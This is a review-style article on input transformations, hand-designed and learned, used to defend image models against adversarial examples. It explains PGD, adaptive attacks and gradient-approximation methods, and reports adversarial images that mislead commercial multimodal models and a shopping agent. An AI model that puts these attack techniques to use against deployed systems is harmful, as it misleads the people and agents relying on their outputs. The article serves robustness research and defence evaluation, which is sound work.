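# Learned and hand-designed input transformations as defences against adversarial attack

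## What an input transformation is and what it must withstand

An input transformation is a step that changes an image, a sound recording or a text before a machine-learning model processes it. Many systems contain one for ordinary reasons, such as shrinking a photograph to the size a network accepts. As a defence, the step should remove whatever an attacker has hidden in the input and leave enough for the model to answer correctly. Some transformations are hand-designed, and the most familiar of these is JPEG compression. Others are neural networks trained on data. One much-studied kind redraws the whole picture with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Researchers disagree about whether hand-designed or learned transformations protect better, and some think neither protects enough.

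### Adversarial examples

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) defines an adversarial example, for images, as one deliberately manipulated to make a model's prediction wrong. The manipulation, called a perturbation, is usually a faint, noise-like pattern added to the pixels. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first showed the effect in deep networks in 2013, when adding such a pattern to a photograph of a dog made the image classifier AlexNet label it an ostrich.

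The weakness has persisted through several generations of models. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, altered images using only openly available image encoders, then gave them to commercial systems whose internals they could not inspect. They count GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among such systems. The altered images still looked much like the originals, but systems asked to describe them gave answers that matched a different image chosen by the attacker.

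*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why small changes to an input can have a large effect on a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε can raise the sum most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting it where the weight is negative. If the weights have average magnitude m, the sum rises by εmn. For the same ε and m, the effect is therefore larger for images with more input values.

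A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each weight has size 0.01 and an adversarial perturbation changes each value by an ε of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, each change shifts the weighted sum by roughly 0.0003. These shifts all have the same sign, so together they move the sum by about 47. Random noise of the same strength may look similar, but it typically moves the sum by only about 0.1 because its contributions mostly cancel.

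Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks, though not linear, come close because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, instead trace adversarial vulnerability to networks that store more features than they have dimensions, so that features interfere with one another and an attacker can add up the interference. In an older account, which Elimadi (2026) summarises in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, models rely on patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary data but do not survive small changes. Neither of these alternatives is generally accepted. If the older account is right that the fragile patterns carry real information, a transformation that removes them should also somewhat reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures.

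### Measuring a defence

The defended system applies a transformation g to the input x and then runs the model f on the result, so it computes f(g(x)). In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) wanted g to remove the perturbation, keep enough of the picture for correct classification, and still work when the attacker has information about the defence. A transformation meant to do this is also called a purifier.

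Any test needs a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Without one, the attacker could replace a photo of a dog with a photo of an ostrich. The usual budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. Digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by up to eight levels, which people rarely notice. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, also tested 64/255, a change people do notice, after checking that two annotators could still recognise the products in the altered photos. Other studies limit the total change across the picture instead, and scores under the two kinds of limit are not comparable.

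An input transformation can lower clean accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on inputs that nobody has attacked. The loss depends on both the transformation and how an engineer installs it. Lin and colleagues tested a diffusion purifier called Divide-and-Conquer on questions about text in photographs. Clean accuracy fell by 4.0 percentage points when they ran the purifier at the photograph's own resolution, and by 35.7 points when they first shrank the photograph to the size the diffusion model expects.

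Robust accuracy is the share of correct answers under attack. In another test, an agent built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B had to pick the right product from five on a web-shop page, while the attacker altered the photo of one wrong product within the 64/255 budget. When the agent's input was first put through heavy JPEG compression (quality 10), it chose correctly on 68.3% of 60 attacked pages. Any robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on the true value, because a stronger attack could lower it and testing cannot rule out a stronger one.

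### How the attacker searches

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack for testing defences. PGD needs a loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse.

1. Start from the original picture plus a small random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each pixel value, it gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
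3. Move every value a small distance α in that direction, ignoring how steep the gradient is.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed further from the original than the budget ε allows.
5. Repeat from step 2, for ten rounds in some studies and for hundreds in others.

In symbols, with y the correct answer and Π the pulling back,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

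Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers far above the rest, and the researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better. Their evidence came from networks with no input transformation, where the gradient is available and accurate.

A transformation can interfere with step 2. JPEG rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient is zero. A diffusion purifier draws fresh noise on every run, so a gradient from one run may be misleading for the next. Attackers can address the first problem with BPDA, which replaces the transformation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and the second with EOT, which averages gradients over many random draws. If an evaluator omits these methods,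 the result may be gradient masking, where the attack fails because it lacks a usable gradient even though the defended system is as fragile as before.

### Two attackers, and a word to distrust

A defence-unaware attacker knows the model f but not that the transformation g exists. This attacker runs PGD on f alone and sends the result to the defended system, where g may scramble it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists this procedure as "non-adaptive; easy to defend". An adaptive attacker knows g and designs the attack against f(g(x)).

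A defence can perform much worse against an attacker who accounts for it than against one who doesn't. In an earlier test that Lin and colleagues cite, JPEG at quality 75 cut the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, but optimising the attack through the same compression brought it back to 53.3%. The 68.3% that JPEG kept in the web shop was also measured against an attacker unaware of the defence.

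Both kinds of attacker exist in practice. Someone who posts an altered photo may not know how a particular site processes images, while someone attacking a defence with public code can study it first. A high score against the first kind of attacker is therefore useful, but it does not measure how well the defence withstands the second.

Papers use "grey-box" in two senses, so the label can mean a weak attacker in one paper and a fairly strong one in another. For Guo and colleagues, and for Lin and colleagues, a grey-box attacker knows the model but is unaware of the defence. In *MagNet* (2017), which describes an early defence built from trained networks, the grey-box attacker knows everything about the defence except its parameters. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in a sense close to MagNet's, for an attacker who knows the defence and can run it forwards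 but cannot compute gradients through it. It calls the attacker who is unaware of the defence "black-box", a word that many others reserve for an attacker without access to the model.

### From fixed rules to trained networks

Input transformations range from hand-designed to learned, with fixed rules at the hand-designed end. Guo and colleagues tried JPEG compression at quality 75 and a reduction of each colour value to 3 bits, which leaves eight levels. Neither has trained parts, and each always gives the same output for the same picture.

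A fixed rule can also have random settings. In the same study, one defence cut 30 random crops from each picture, enlarged them and averaged the model's predictions. Another removed random pixels and rebuilt the smoothest picture consistent with the rest. A third, image quilting, replaced each small patch with a similar one from a database of a million patches taken from clean photographs. Quilting involves no training, but its output depends on a large dataset, so the distinction between hand-designed and learned transformations is not entirely sharp.

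Some transformations are partly learned, in that people design the procedure but fit its numbers to data. JPEG cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as 64 frequencies and rounds the strength of each frequency to a multiple of some step size. A quantisation table lists the step sizes, and the standard table suits human eyes. Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, fitted a new table to counter attacks. They compared how strongly perturbations and ordinary image content show up at each frequency, then searched over 15 ways of dividing the frequencies into a gently rounded group and a coarsely rounded one, with many step sizes for the coarse group. They tested each combination on 1,000 clean and 200 attacked images and kept the one that undid the most attacks while lowering clean accuracy by less than 1%. The coarse group's step size was 50, and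 the gentle group's was 16, which they derived from the size of perturbation they expected. The result still runs like JPEG, with no neural network, but its numbers come partly from attacked images.

Data determine far more of a transformation when it is a trained network. The learned compressors that Räber and colleagues tested use one network to compress the image into a compact code and another to rebuild it. Training sets the networks' parameters, but people still choose how much weight to give a small code, closeness to the original, and realism, meaning how well the outputs as a group match natural images.

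Diffusion purifiers combine a large trained network with a noise level that strongly affects the result. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to the picture up to a chosen level and uses a diffusion model to remove it. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much also destroys the content, so the model produces a convincing picture of something else. Nie and colleagues set the level by hand. Divide-and-Conquer uses two hand-set levels, 0.4 for the regions its attention map picks out and 0.2 elsewhere, on a scale where 1 is the full noising process. A purifier called SSNI estimates a level for each picture, which makes it somewhat more learned than the other two.

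### Why not retrain the model

The main alternative to input transformation is adversarial training, which changes the model f itself. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as a contest in which the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and training adjusts the model's parameters to keep that worst-case loss low. It works, and it remains the benchmark for other defences.

Adversarial training has to generate new attacks as the model trains, which makes training considerably longer on large datasets such as ImageNet. The resulting model also copes less well with kinds of attack it did not train on. In 2022, Nie and colleagues gave both problems as reasons for purifying inputs, and *NADD* (2026), which proposes a diffusion purifier, repeats them.

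Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a related architecture and found an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and the budget. The range was 4.0 to 14.0 points when only exact architecture matches were counted. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255.

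An input transformation runs in front of the model, so the model doesn't need retraining. Räber and colleagues point out that it works with any classifier, including one that the defender downloaded or rents and cannot retrain. Lin and colleagues call it the natural first line of defence for agents built on open models, since anyone who supplies content to such an agent can prepare an attack on their own copy of the model. However, the transformation uses computing time on every input and itself lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

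### Four positions

Supporters of hand-designed transformations argue that a rule that takes little compute and that anyone can inspect removes much of an attack, and that rounding and random choices make the rule hard to bypass. Supporters of learned transformations reply that a network trained on natural images can restore a picture, whereas a fixed rule must either leave the perturbation in or damage the content. Sceptics, from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) to Wang and colleagues, argue that no transformation is enough, because an attacker who takes it into account will usually succeed. Others favour combining a fixed step with a learned one, for instance by adding a set amount of noise and having a network remove it. Some of these designs yield a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a stated size can alter the prediction for a given input.

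## The case for hand-designed transformations

Hand-designed transformations appeal largely because they need no training data or training, and the model behind them needs no retraining. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) recommended JPEG as a defence partly because most operating systems already include it, so people without special expertise can use it. JPEG also requires no knowledge of the model or the attack. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about the large vision models that many applications now share. Retraining such a model is very expensive, and if it also supplies visual input to a language model, changing it may stop the two from working together.

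Supporters also argue that a fixed rule gives an attacker less to exploit. A learned purifier is a neural network, so an attacker can follow its gradients. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) objected to MagNet, the early defence built from trained networks, on the grounds that an attacker who knows about it can compute gradients through the entire system. A rule such as "round to the nearest of eight levels" has no trained parameters, and anyone can work out by hand what it does to a given pixel.

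### Rounding colour values

Bit-depth reduction is the simplest of these rules. To go from the usual 8 bits per colour value (256 levels) to i bits, Xu and colleagues put the value x on a scale from 0 to 1, multiply it by 2^i − 1, round to the nearest whole number and divide again:

$$g(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\left((2^i - 1)\,x\right)}{2^i - 1}.$$

Reducing an image's bit depth is meant to round away a perturbation of a few levels while keeping the picture recognisable. Guo and colleagues used 3 bits, so the eight remaining levels lie about 36 apart, at 0, 36, 73 and so on up to 255. The rounding thresholds are halfway between neighbouring levels, with the lowest at about 18.

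Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most 8. A value of 5 can rise to 13, which still rounds to 0, but a value of 15 can rise to 23, which rounds to 36 instead of 0. A value can cross a rounding threshold only if it starts within 8 of one. Sixteen of the 256 possible values are that close to each of the seven thresholds, for a total of 112, or about 44%. Rounding erases any change to the other 56%. When a value does cross a threshold, rounding magnifies a change of 8 or less to 36.

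*Defensive Quantization* (2019) describes the same two effects in networks that round their internal values to save computation, where rounding removes small disturbances and enlarges bigger ones. *Walking on the Edge* (2019), which studies attacks that round the picture after every step, also found that rounding often cancels a small step completely.

An attacker unaware of the defence takes the direction of each change from the model's gradient and ignores the thresholds. A pixel value near a threshold therefore crosses it only if the attacker happens to move the value in that direction. If pixel values are spread evenly, a full change of 8 makes about 22% of them cross. Each crossing changes the rounded value by 36, and 22% of 36 is 8, so the average change is as large after rounding as before. In the linear model with 150,528 inputs described earlier, the attack would still shift the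 sum by about 47. Rounding concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels, which the attacker did not choose. This can undo an attack that only just caused an error, but it should do much less against one that succeeded with some margin.

Xu and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They attacked 100 ImageNet photographs with several methods, none adapted to the defence, and then rounded the results to 4 bits. The version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that looks for the smallest total change needed to cause an error had cut accuracy to 10% or less, and rounding restored it to between 82% and 84%. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is PGD with a single full-sized step, moved each value by only about two levels, but accuracy after rounding was just 5%. Rounding lowered accuracy on clean images from 69.7% to 68.0%.

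An adaptive attacker can include the rounding in the search and keep adjusting the picture until the model still misclassifies it after rounding. Raising a value just below a threshold by one level makes the rounded value jump by 36. In an extreme example from Xu and colleagues, rounding to 1 bit makes every pixel black or white. An attacker can set each pixel to 0.49 or 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, which looks uniformly grey to a person but rounds to any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. Xu and colleagues did not recommend rounding as a defence on its own. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) found that it gave no substantial protection on three sets of colour images once the attacker accounted for it.

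### Comparing predictions before and after

Xu and colleagues used rounding to detect attacks, in a method called feature squeezing. It runs the model on the original picture and on a copy with rounded pixel values. The two predictions should be similar for a clean picture, but may differ sharply if the picture contains an adversarial perturbation that rounding disrupts. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, which gives a score from 0 to 2, and rejects the picture if the score exceeds a limit. The researchers set the limit using only clean pictures, aiming to reject no more than 5% of them.

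For photographs, the detector made three simplified copies and kept the highest score. The first copy had 5-bit colour; the second used a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours; and the third used non-local means, which averages similar patches from different parts of the picture. On ImageNet, the detector caught 86% of successful attacks and wrongly rejected 8% of clean pictures. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it caught 98% and wrongly rejected 4%.

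This makes an adaptive attack harder, because the attacker must fool the model on the original picture and keep its predictions on the simplified copies close to that wrong answer. Xu and colleagues tried such an attack on MNIST. It succeeded on 68% of digits with no limit on pixel changes, but on only 1% when they capped each change at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That 1% probably understates the risk, because they trimmed finished perturbations to fit the cap instead of searching for new ones within it. Digits are also an easy case for rounding, because most of their pixels are nearly black or white and so lie far from the single threshold.

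### JPEG compression

JPEG also rounds, but it rounds patterns instead of individual pixels. Compression and decompression work as follows.

1. Convert the red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Shrink the colour channels, since people notice fine detail in colour less than in brightness.
3. Use the discrete cosine transform to find the strengths of the 64 frequencies in each block of 8 by 8 pixels. Each frequency is a fixed wave pattern, ranging from a uniform tone to a fine checkerboard.
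4. Divide the strength of each pattern by its entry in the quantisation table and round to a whole number.
5. To recover a picture, multiply by the table entries again and reverse the earlier steps.

If p(x, y) is the pixel value at position (x, y) in the block, the strength of the pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

$$F(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,c(u)\,c(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} p(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16},$$

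where c(0) is 1/√2 and c is 1 otherwise. With Q(u, v) as the table entry, the strength after compression is Q(u, v) · round(F(u, v)/Q(u, v)).

JPEG divides the strength of each pattern by its entry in a quantization table and rounds the result. Most fine patterns have larger entries, so JPEG rounds them more coarsely. A lower quality setting makes all the entries larger. In the brightness table commonly used at quality 50, the entry is 16 for the uniform tone and 99 for the finest pattern. If both have strength 30, the finest pattern disappears because 30/99 rounds to 0, while the uniform tone is restored as 32 because 30/16 rounds to 2 and decompression multiplies that by 16.

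Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) argued in *SHIELD* that JPEG suits the problem well because attack methods do not try to preserve a picture's normal mix of coarse and fine patterns, so they tend to add fine ones, which JPEG removes. But this argument depends on the attacker not adapting. An attacker who knows about JPEG can put more of the perturbation into coarse patterns. For example, brightening all 64 pixels of a block by 8 raises the strength of the uniform tone by 64, which is exactly four steps of 16, so the change passes through this table intact.

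The earliest tests showed that JPEG's benefit depends on the size of the perturbation. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, attacked an ImageNet classifier with FGSM and then compressed the pictures at quality 75. A change of 1/255 per value cut accuracy from 58% to 23%, and JPEG brought it back to 48%. At 10/255, JPEG raised accuracy only from 9% to 17%, and the paper calls JPEG "far from a solution". To check whether any similar disturbance would help, the researchers took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked picture, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the attacked picture. Accuracy at 1/255 then fell to 7%, so the recovery depended on where JPEG made its changes as well as their size.

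Das and colleagues repeated the exercise in *SHIELD* with all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and several attacks by an attacker unaware of the defence. DeepFool, which looks for a very small change, cut accuracy from 75.6% to 9.8%. JPEG compression at quality 90 restored it to 74.4%. Against a stronger attack that repeats FGSM several times, the same setting restored accuracy to 55.2%. Compressing to quality 20 raised this to 62.4% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures to 67.7%. Compressing all 50,000 pictures took no more than 107 seconds on a desktop processor, or about two milliseconds each. A median filter took at least 14 times as long, and a form of total variation denoising took at least 22 times as long.

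### Moving and rebuilding the picture

Guo and colleagues compared bit-depth reduction and JPEG with three transformations that change a picture more drastically. The simplest is random cropping. They took 30 crops of 90 by 90 pixels from each 224 by 224 picture. Each crop covers about 16% of the picture, so the model never receives the whole perturbation, or any part of it at the scale for which the attacker designed it. Cropping also changes the position and scale of objects, but classifiers can usually handle this because their training includes random crops.

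Total variation minimisation, which rebuilds the picture from some of its pixels, keeps each pixel value with probability one half and then looks for a new picture z that is close to the attacked picture x at the kept positions and has as little fine variation as possible:

$$\min_z \; \lVert M \odot (z - x) \rVert_2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(z).$$

Here M is 1 at the kept positions and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies position by position. The total variation TV(z) sums the sizes of the differences between adjacent rows of pixels and between adjacent columns. A faint, noisy perturbation raises TV a lot, so the minimisation smooths it away. The weight λ, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.03, controls the trade-off between closeness and smoothness. If λ is too large, the minimisation also removes texture that the model needs.

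Image quilting goes further and replaces every pixel with material from a database of patches taken from clean photographs, so no perturbed pixel survives. The patches in this study measured 5 by 5 pixels. For each part of the picture, quilting uses either the most similar patch or a random choice from the ten most similar. Where neighbouring patches overlap, it cuts along the line where the join shows least. The attacker can still influence the result, because the perturbed pixels determine which patches the method selects. The claim that anyone can read a hand-designed rule also applies less well to quilting than to rounding, because predicting quilting's output requires the whole database.

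### The 2017 test

Guo and colleagues tested all five transformations on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a standard classifier that scored 76% on clean pictures. They attacked it with FGSM, repeated FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They measured the size of each perturbation across the whole picture, as a fraction of the size of the picture, and tested perturbations of up to about 8%.

When the attacker had access to the classifier but did not know about the transformation, the classifier correctly labelled 40% to 60% of attacked pictures with random crops, and 30% to 40% with total variation minimisation or quilting. Accuracy with quilting hardly fell as the attacks grew stronger, but quilting noticeably lowered accuracy on clean pictures because the classifier had not been trained on quilted images.

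The researchers then retrained the classifier on transformed images and tested it on attacks prepared against the original version. Quilting now withstood 80% to 90% of them. Guo and colleagues called this a black-box test because the attacker had no access to the retrained network. In their summary, they said their best defences removed 60% of strong attacks by attackers who did not know about the defence and 90% of strong black-box attacks.

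In a further test, the attacker had access to the retrained classifier but still did not know about the transformation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at a perturbation size of 6%. The last column gives results for a network that other researchers had adversarially trained on FGSM examples.

| Attack | Random crops | Total variation minimisation | Quilting | Adversarial training on FGSM |
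|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 80.3 |
| FGSM | 49.5 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 69.2 |
| Repeated FGSM | 43.9 | 41.0 | 33.2 | 5.1 |
| DeepFool | 44.9 | 44.7 | 34.5 | 1.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 41.1 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 22.2 |

The transformations did far better than adversarial training against every attack except FGSM, but the comparison favours them. The attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network and nothing about the transformations, an advantage that Guo and colleagues acknowledged. The adversarial training also used only single-step attacks, whereas the form that became the benchmark uses PGD.

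The best results also required retraining the classifier, and avoiding retraining is one of the main advantages of a hand-designed transformation. For a defender who cannot retrain, the relevant scores are the lower ones from the unmodified classifier. No attacker in the study knew which transformation was in use, so neither set of results measures how well the defences work against an adaptive attacker.

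### The argument from missing gradients

Guo and colleagues gave a reason to expect their defences to withstand an attacker who knew about them. Some transformations give an attack no useful gradient. Quilting chooses a patch from a list, and a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves that choice unchanged. Total variation minimisation solves an optimisation problem whose terms depend on a random selection of pixels. They judged median filtering a weak defence because gradients pass through it easily.

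Randomness was also part of the argument. If the defence produces a different picture each time, the attacker needs one perturbation that fools the model on most of the possible outputs, which is harder than fooling it on a single output. Guo and colleagues therefore expected total variation minimisation and quilting to be stronger than bit-depth reduction and JPEG, which always give the same result for a given image.

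This argument failed within months, when attackers showed that approximate and averaged gradients are good enough. *DRIFT* (2025) again found JPEG's robust accuracy close to zero against attackers who use such gradients. The failure does not affect the claims about cost and convenience, or the results against defence-unaware attackers. But a fixed transformation has to remove the perturbation to be a useful defence, since making the gradient hard to compute gives little protection.

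### The position today

Belousov and colleagues extend the idea of removal with Floyd-Steinberg dithering, an old printing technique. It rounds each pixel to one of a few levels, then passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels it has not yet processed. A region of medium grey becomes a mixture of lighter and darker dots with the right average, so the picture keeps more of its content than under plain rounding. A blur can then smooth out the dots.

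They tested this on DINOv2, an openly available vision model, with perturbations limited to 3/255. The strongest attack in the study, SIA, averages gradients over randomly resized, rotated and otherwise altered copies of the picture, so that the perturbation still works after many kinds of processing. It cut accuracy from 94.9% to 0.4%. With three levels per colour, plain rounding restored accuracy to 65.7%, dithering to 75.2%, and dithering with blur to 79.6%. Dithering with blur lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about four points, to 90.8%. A diffusion model set to remove a lot of noise scored almost the same under attack but lost about 14 points on clean pictures. Much of the benefit came from the blur, which alone reached 69.7% under SIA and did about as well as the full combination against ordinary PGD.

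Unlike Guo and colleagues, Belousov and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the dithering. Accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 77.3%, but the attack may have been weak. In half of the settings they tried, it rounded the picture at every step of the search. With such a setting, it barely worked even on the undefended model, which kept 91.6% accuracy. The search they describe also included the rounding but not the blur, which is smooth and easy for an attacker to include.

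Other recent work uses familiar transformations. *MissClick* (2026) reports that JPEG compression or a slight blur greatly weakened attacks designed without knowledge of the defence, in tests on models that locate buttons on a screen, but that this does not establish robustness against an attacker who adapts to it. Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *MOAT*, use fixed steps against attacks meant to waste computing power. Some vision models save computation by ignoring unimportant parts of an image, and an attacker can make every part seem important. The defence resizes the image by a random amount of up to 10%, applies a median filter and compresses it with JPEG at quality 75.

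On one model, the attack raised the computation per picture from 3.12 to 3.98 billion operations. The defence reduced this to 3.26 billion but lowered clean accuracy from 83.5% to 76.5%. Gentler settings kept clean accuracy at 79.1% but stopped less of the attack, while the harshest settings stopped nearly all of it but reduced clean accuracy to 51.4%. Goyal and colleagues still cite JPEG's lack of a usable gradient as an advantage, but the attack they tested did not include the transformations in its search.

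## The case for learned transformations

Supporters of learned transformations see the main weakness of a fixed rule as its uniform treatment of every picture. Rounding to eight levels, for example, erases faint shadows as readily as faint perturbations. *MagNet* similarly objects that adding random noise as a defence changes clean and attacked pictures "randomly and blindly", since the rule contains no information about what clean pictures look like.

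Fixed rules also add artefacts. Räber and colleagues point out that JPEG artefacts can make an image unlike those the classifier was trained on, so it may make mistakes even when the perturbation is gone. A network trained on natural images could avoid both problems. If compression discards the exact texture of the leaves on a tree, the network can fill in new leaves that look natural. The new texture resembles the classifier's training images and helps to obscure whatever remains of the attack.

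Most of these defences assume that natural pictures occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, since almost any random choice of 150,528 values gives static. Researchers call this part the manifold of natural images, and many suspect that a perturbation pushes a picture slightly off it. A learned transformation should then move the picture back, and designs differ mainly in how they do this.

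### Autoencoders

The MagNet defence uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to copy its input to its output by way of a simpler internal description. Its designers trained it only on clean pictures, minimising the average squared difference between each picture x and its copy ae(x):

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i - ae(x_i)\rVert_2^2.$$

The autoencoder learns to reproduce patterns common in clean pictures. A perturbation does not follow those patterns, so the autoencoder's copy should lose much of it. MagNet also uses autoencoders to detect attacks, and rejects a picture if it differs from its copy by more than a set amount. Another detector compares the classifier's predictions for the picture and the copy, much as feature squeezing does with rounded pictures.

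Training requires no attacked pictures, so the defence is not tied to one kind of attack. When the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence, MagNet correctly classified or rejected more than 99% of attacked MNIST digits for nine of ten attacks. The designers then ran an attack through the autoencoder and classifier together, and every picture it produced fooled the autoencoder.

MagNet (2017) trained several autoencoders, with a penalty for resembling one another, and picked one at random for each use. This raised accuracy from 0 to 80% against an attacker who did not know which one would run. Later that year, however, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reported that MagNet was not robust.

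### Searching a generator's outputs

An autoencoder can copy part of a perturbation into its output. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) is meant to prevent this by giving the classifier only pictures made by a generator. The generator G comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network turns a short list of random numbers z into a picture while another learns to tell such pictures from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generated pictures increasingly realistic.

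To purify a picture x, Defense-GAN looks for the numbers that make the generator's output as close to it as possible:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z}\ \lVert G(z) - x\rVert_2^2.$$

The defence starts from a random z, improves it with a fixed number of gradient steps, and repeats the search from several other starting points. The classifier receives G(z\*) instead of the original pixels. As with quilting, the perturbed pixels can still influence which replacement the search finds.

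If the generator has learned the distribution of clean pictures perfectly, it can reproduce any clean picture almost exactly, so purification does not reduce accuracy on clean pictures. The perturbation follows a different distribution, so the generator should be unable to reproduce it. Both claims depend on a very good generator. Samangouei and colleagues tested theirs on handwritten digits and small greyscale pictures of clothing, which are much easier to generate than photographs.

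Nie and colleagues later tested GAN purifiers on face photographs, using a classifier that detects whether a person is wearing glasses. The attacker could change each value by up to 16/255 and used BPDA and EOT. A purifier that searched for z by optimisation, as Defense-GAN does, had 97.8% clean accuracy but only 10.8% robust accuracy. One plausible reason is that a generator flexible enough to match almost any face can also match part of the perturbation. Choosing z with a trained network instead raised robust accuracy to 75.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 94.0%. DiffPure reached 90.6% robust accuracy with about the same clean accuracy as the trained network.

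### Training on the classifier's response

A purifier that restores pixels well can still fail to protect the classifier. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a network on pairs of clean and attacked ImageNet pictures to estimate the perturbation and subtract it. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the network cut the average pixel difference from the clean picture by more than half, but the classifier's accuracy was 13.8%, slightly below the 14.4% it reached with no defence.

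They traced the failure to what they call error amplification. The small perturbation left over after denoising grows as it passes through the classifier's layers, and by the top layer it is nearly as disruptive as the original attack. So they trained the denoiser to match the classifier's internal values instead of the pixels. With x as the clean picture, x̂ as the denoised one and f_l as the classifier's values at layer l, the new loss is

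$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\rVert_1.$$

When l was the layer just before the final probabilities, accuracy at 16/255 rose to 69.2%, and clean accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 76.2%. An adversarially trained classifier scored 58.0% on the same attacked images. Liao and colleagues call these attacks white-box but admit in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the better term, since the attacker targeted the classifier and ignored the denoiser. The comparison therefore covers only attackers unaware of the defence. A version of the method also won a 2017 competition among 107 teams, which tested each defence against other entrants' attacks.

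The denoiser was trained on 30,000 clean images, while the adversarially trained classifier used 1.2 million. A denoiser trained on 750 kinds of object protected the classifier on 250 others. A denoiser trained with one network's internal values also protected another network, which reached 71.7% accuracy at a perturbation size of 16/255, compared with 72.9% with a denoiser trained specifically for it.

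The denoised pictures differed more from the clean originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked pictures did. The network removed some of the perturbation but also added changes that helped the classifier, and Liao and colleagues suggest regarding it as an "anti-adversarial transformer". Training it requires examples of attacks, which MagNet has the advantage of not needing.

### Learned compressors

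Learned compressors were built to save space, but their training can include an explicit reward for natural-looking output. Räber and colleagues give the usual loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{D} - \beta\,\mathcal{R}.$$

The rate term estimates how many bits the compressed picture needs. Lowering it forces the network to discard information, some of which may come from the attack. The number of bits itself matters less in a defence than in ordinary compression, since nobody has to store or send the compressed picture.

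The distortion D is the average difference between a picture and its reconstruction, for example the squared difference in pixel values. Minimising D keeps the output close to the input, but minimising D alone tends to produce blur, because a network that cannot determine which of several fine textures was present can lower its expected error by averaging them.

The formula for realism, R, is

$$\mathcal{R} = -\,d\left(p_{\hat{X}},\, p_X\right),$$

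where p_X is the distribution of natural images, p_X̂ is the distribution of reconstructions, and d measures the difference between them. R is zero when the two match and negative otherwise, so subtracting βR from a loss that training minimises penalises unnatural output. Realism alone would not be enough. A compressor that ignored its input and returned a random holiday photograph would score perfectly on it. The weights λ and β decide how far the network may depart from the input to make the result look natural.

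Räber and colleagues argue that distortion involves a trade-off that realism avoids, because too little distortion leaves the perturbation in place and too much makes the object unrecognisable. More realism steadily improved robust accuracy under their own attacks. Some compressors let the user change β after training, so the researchers could vary realism within a single network.
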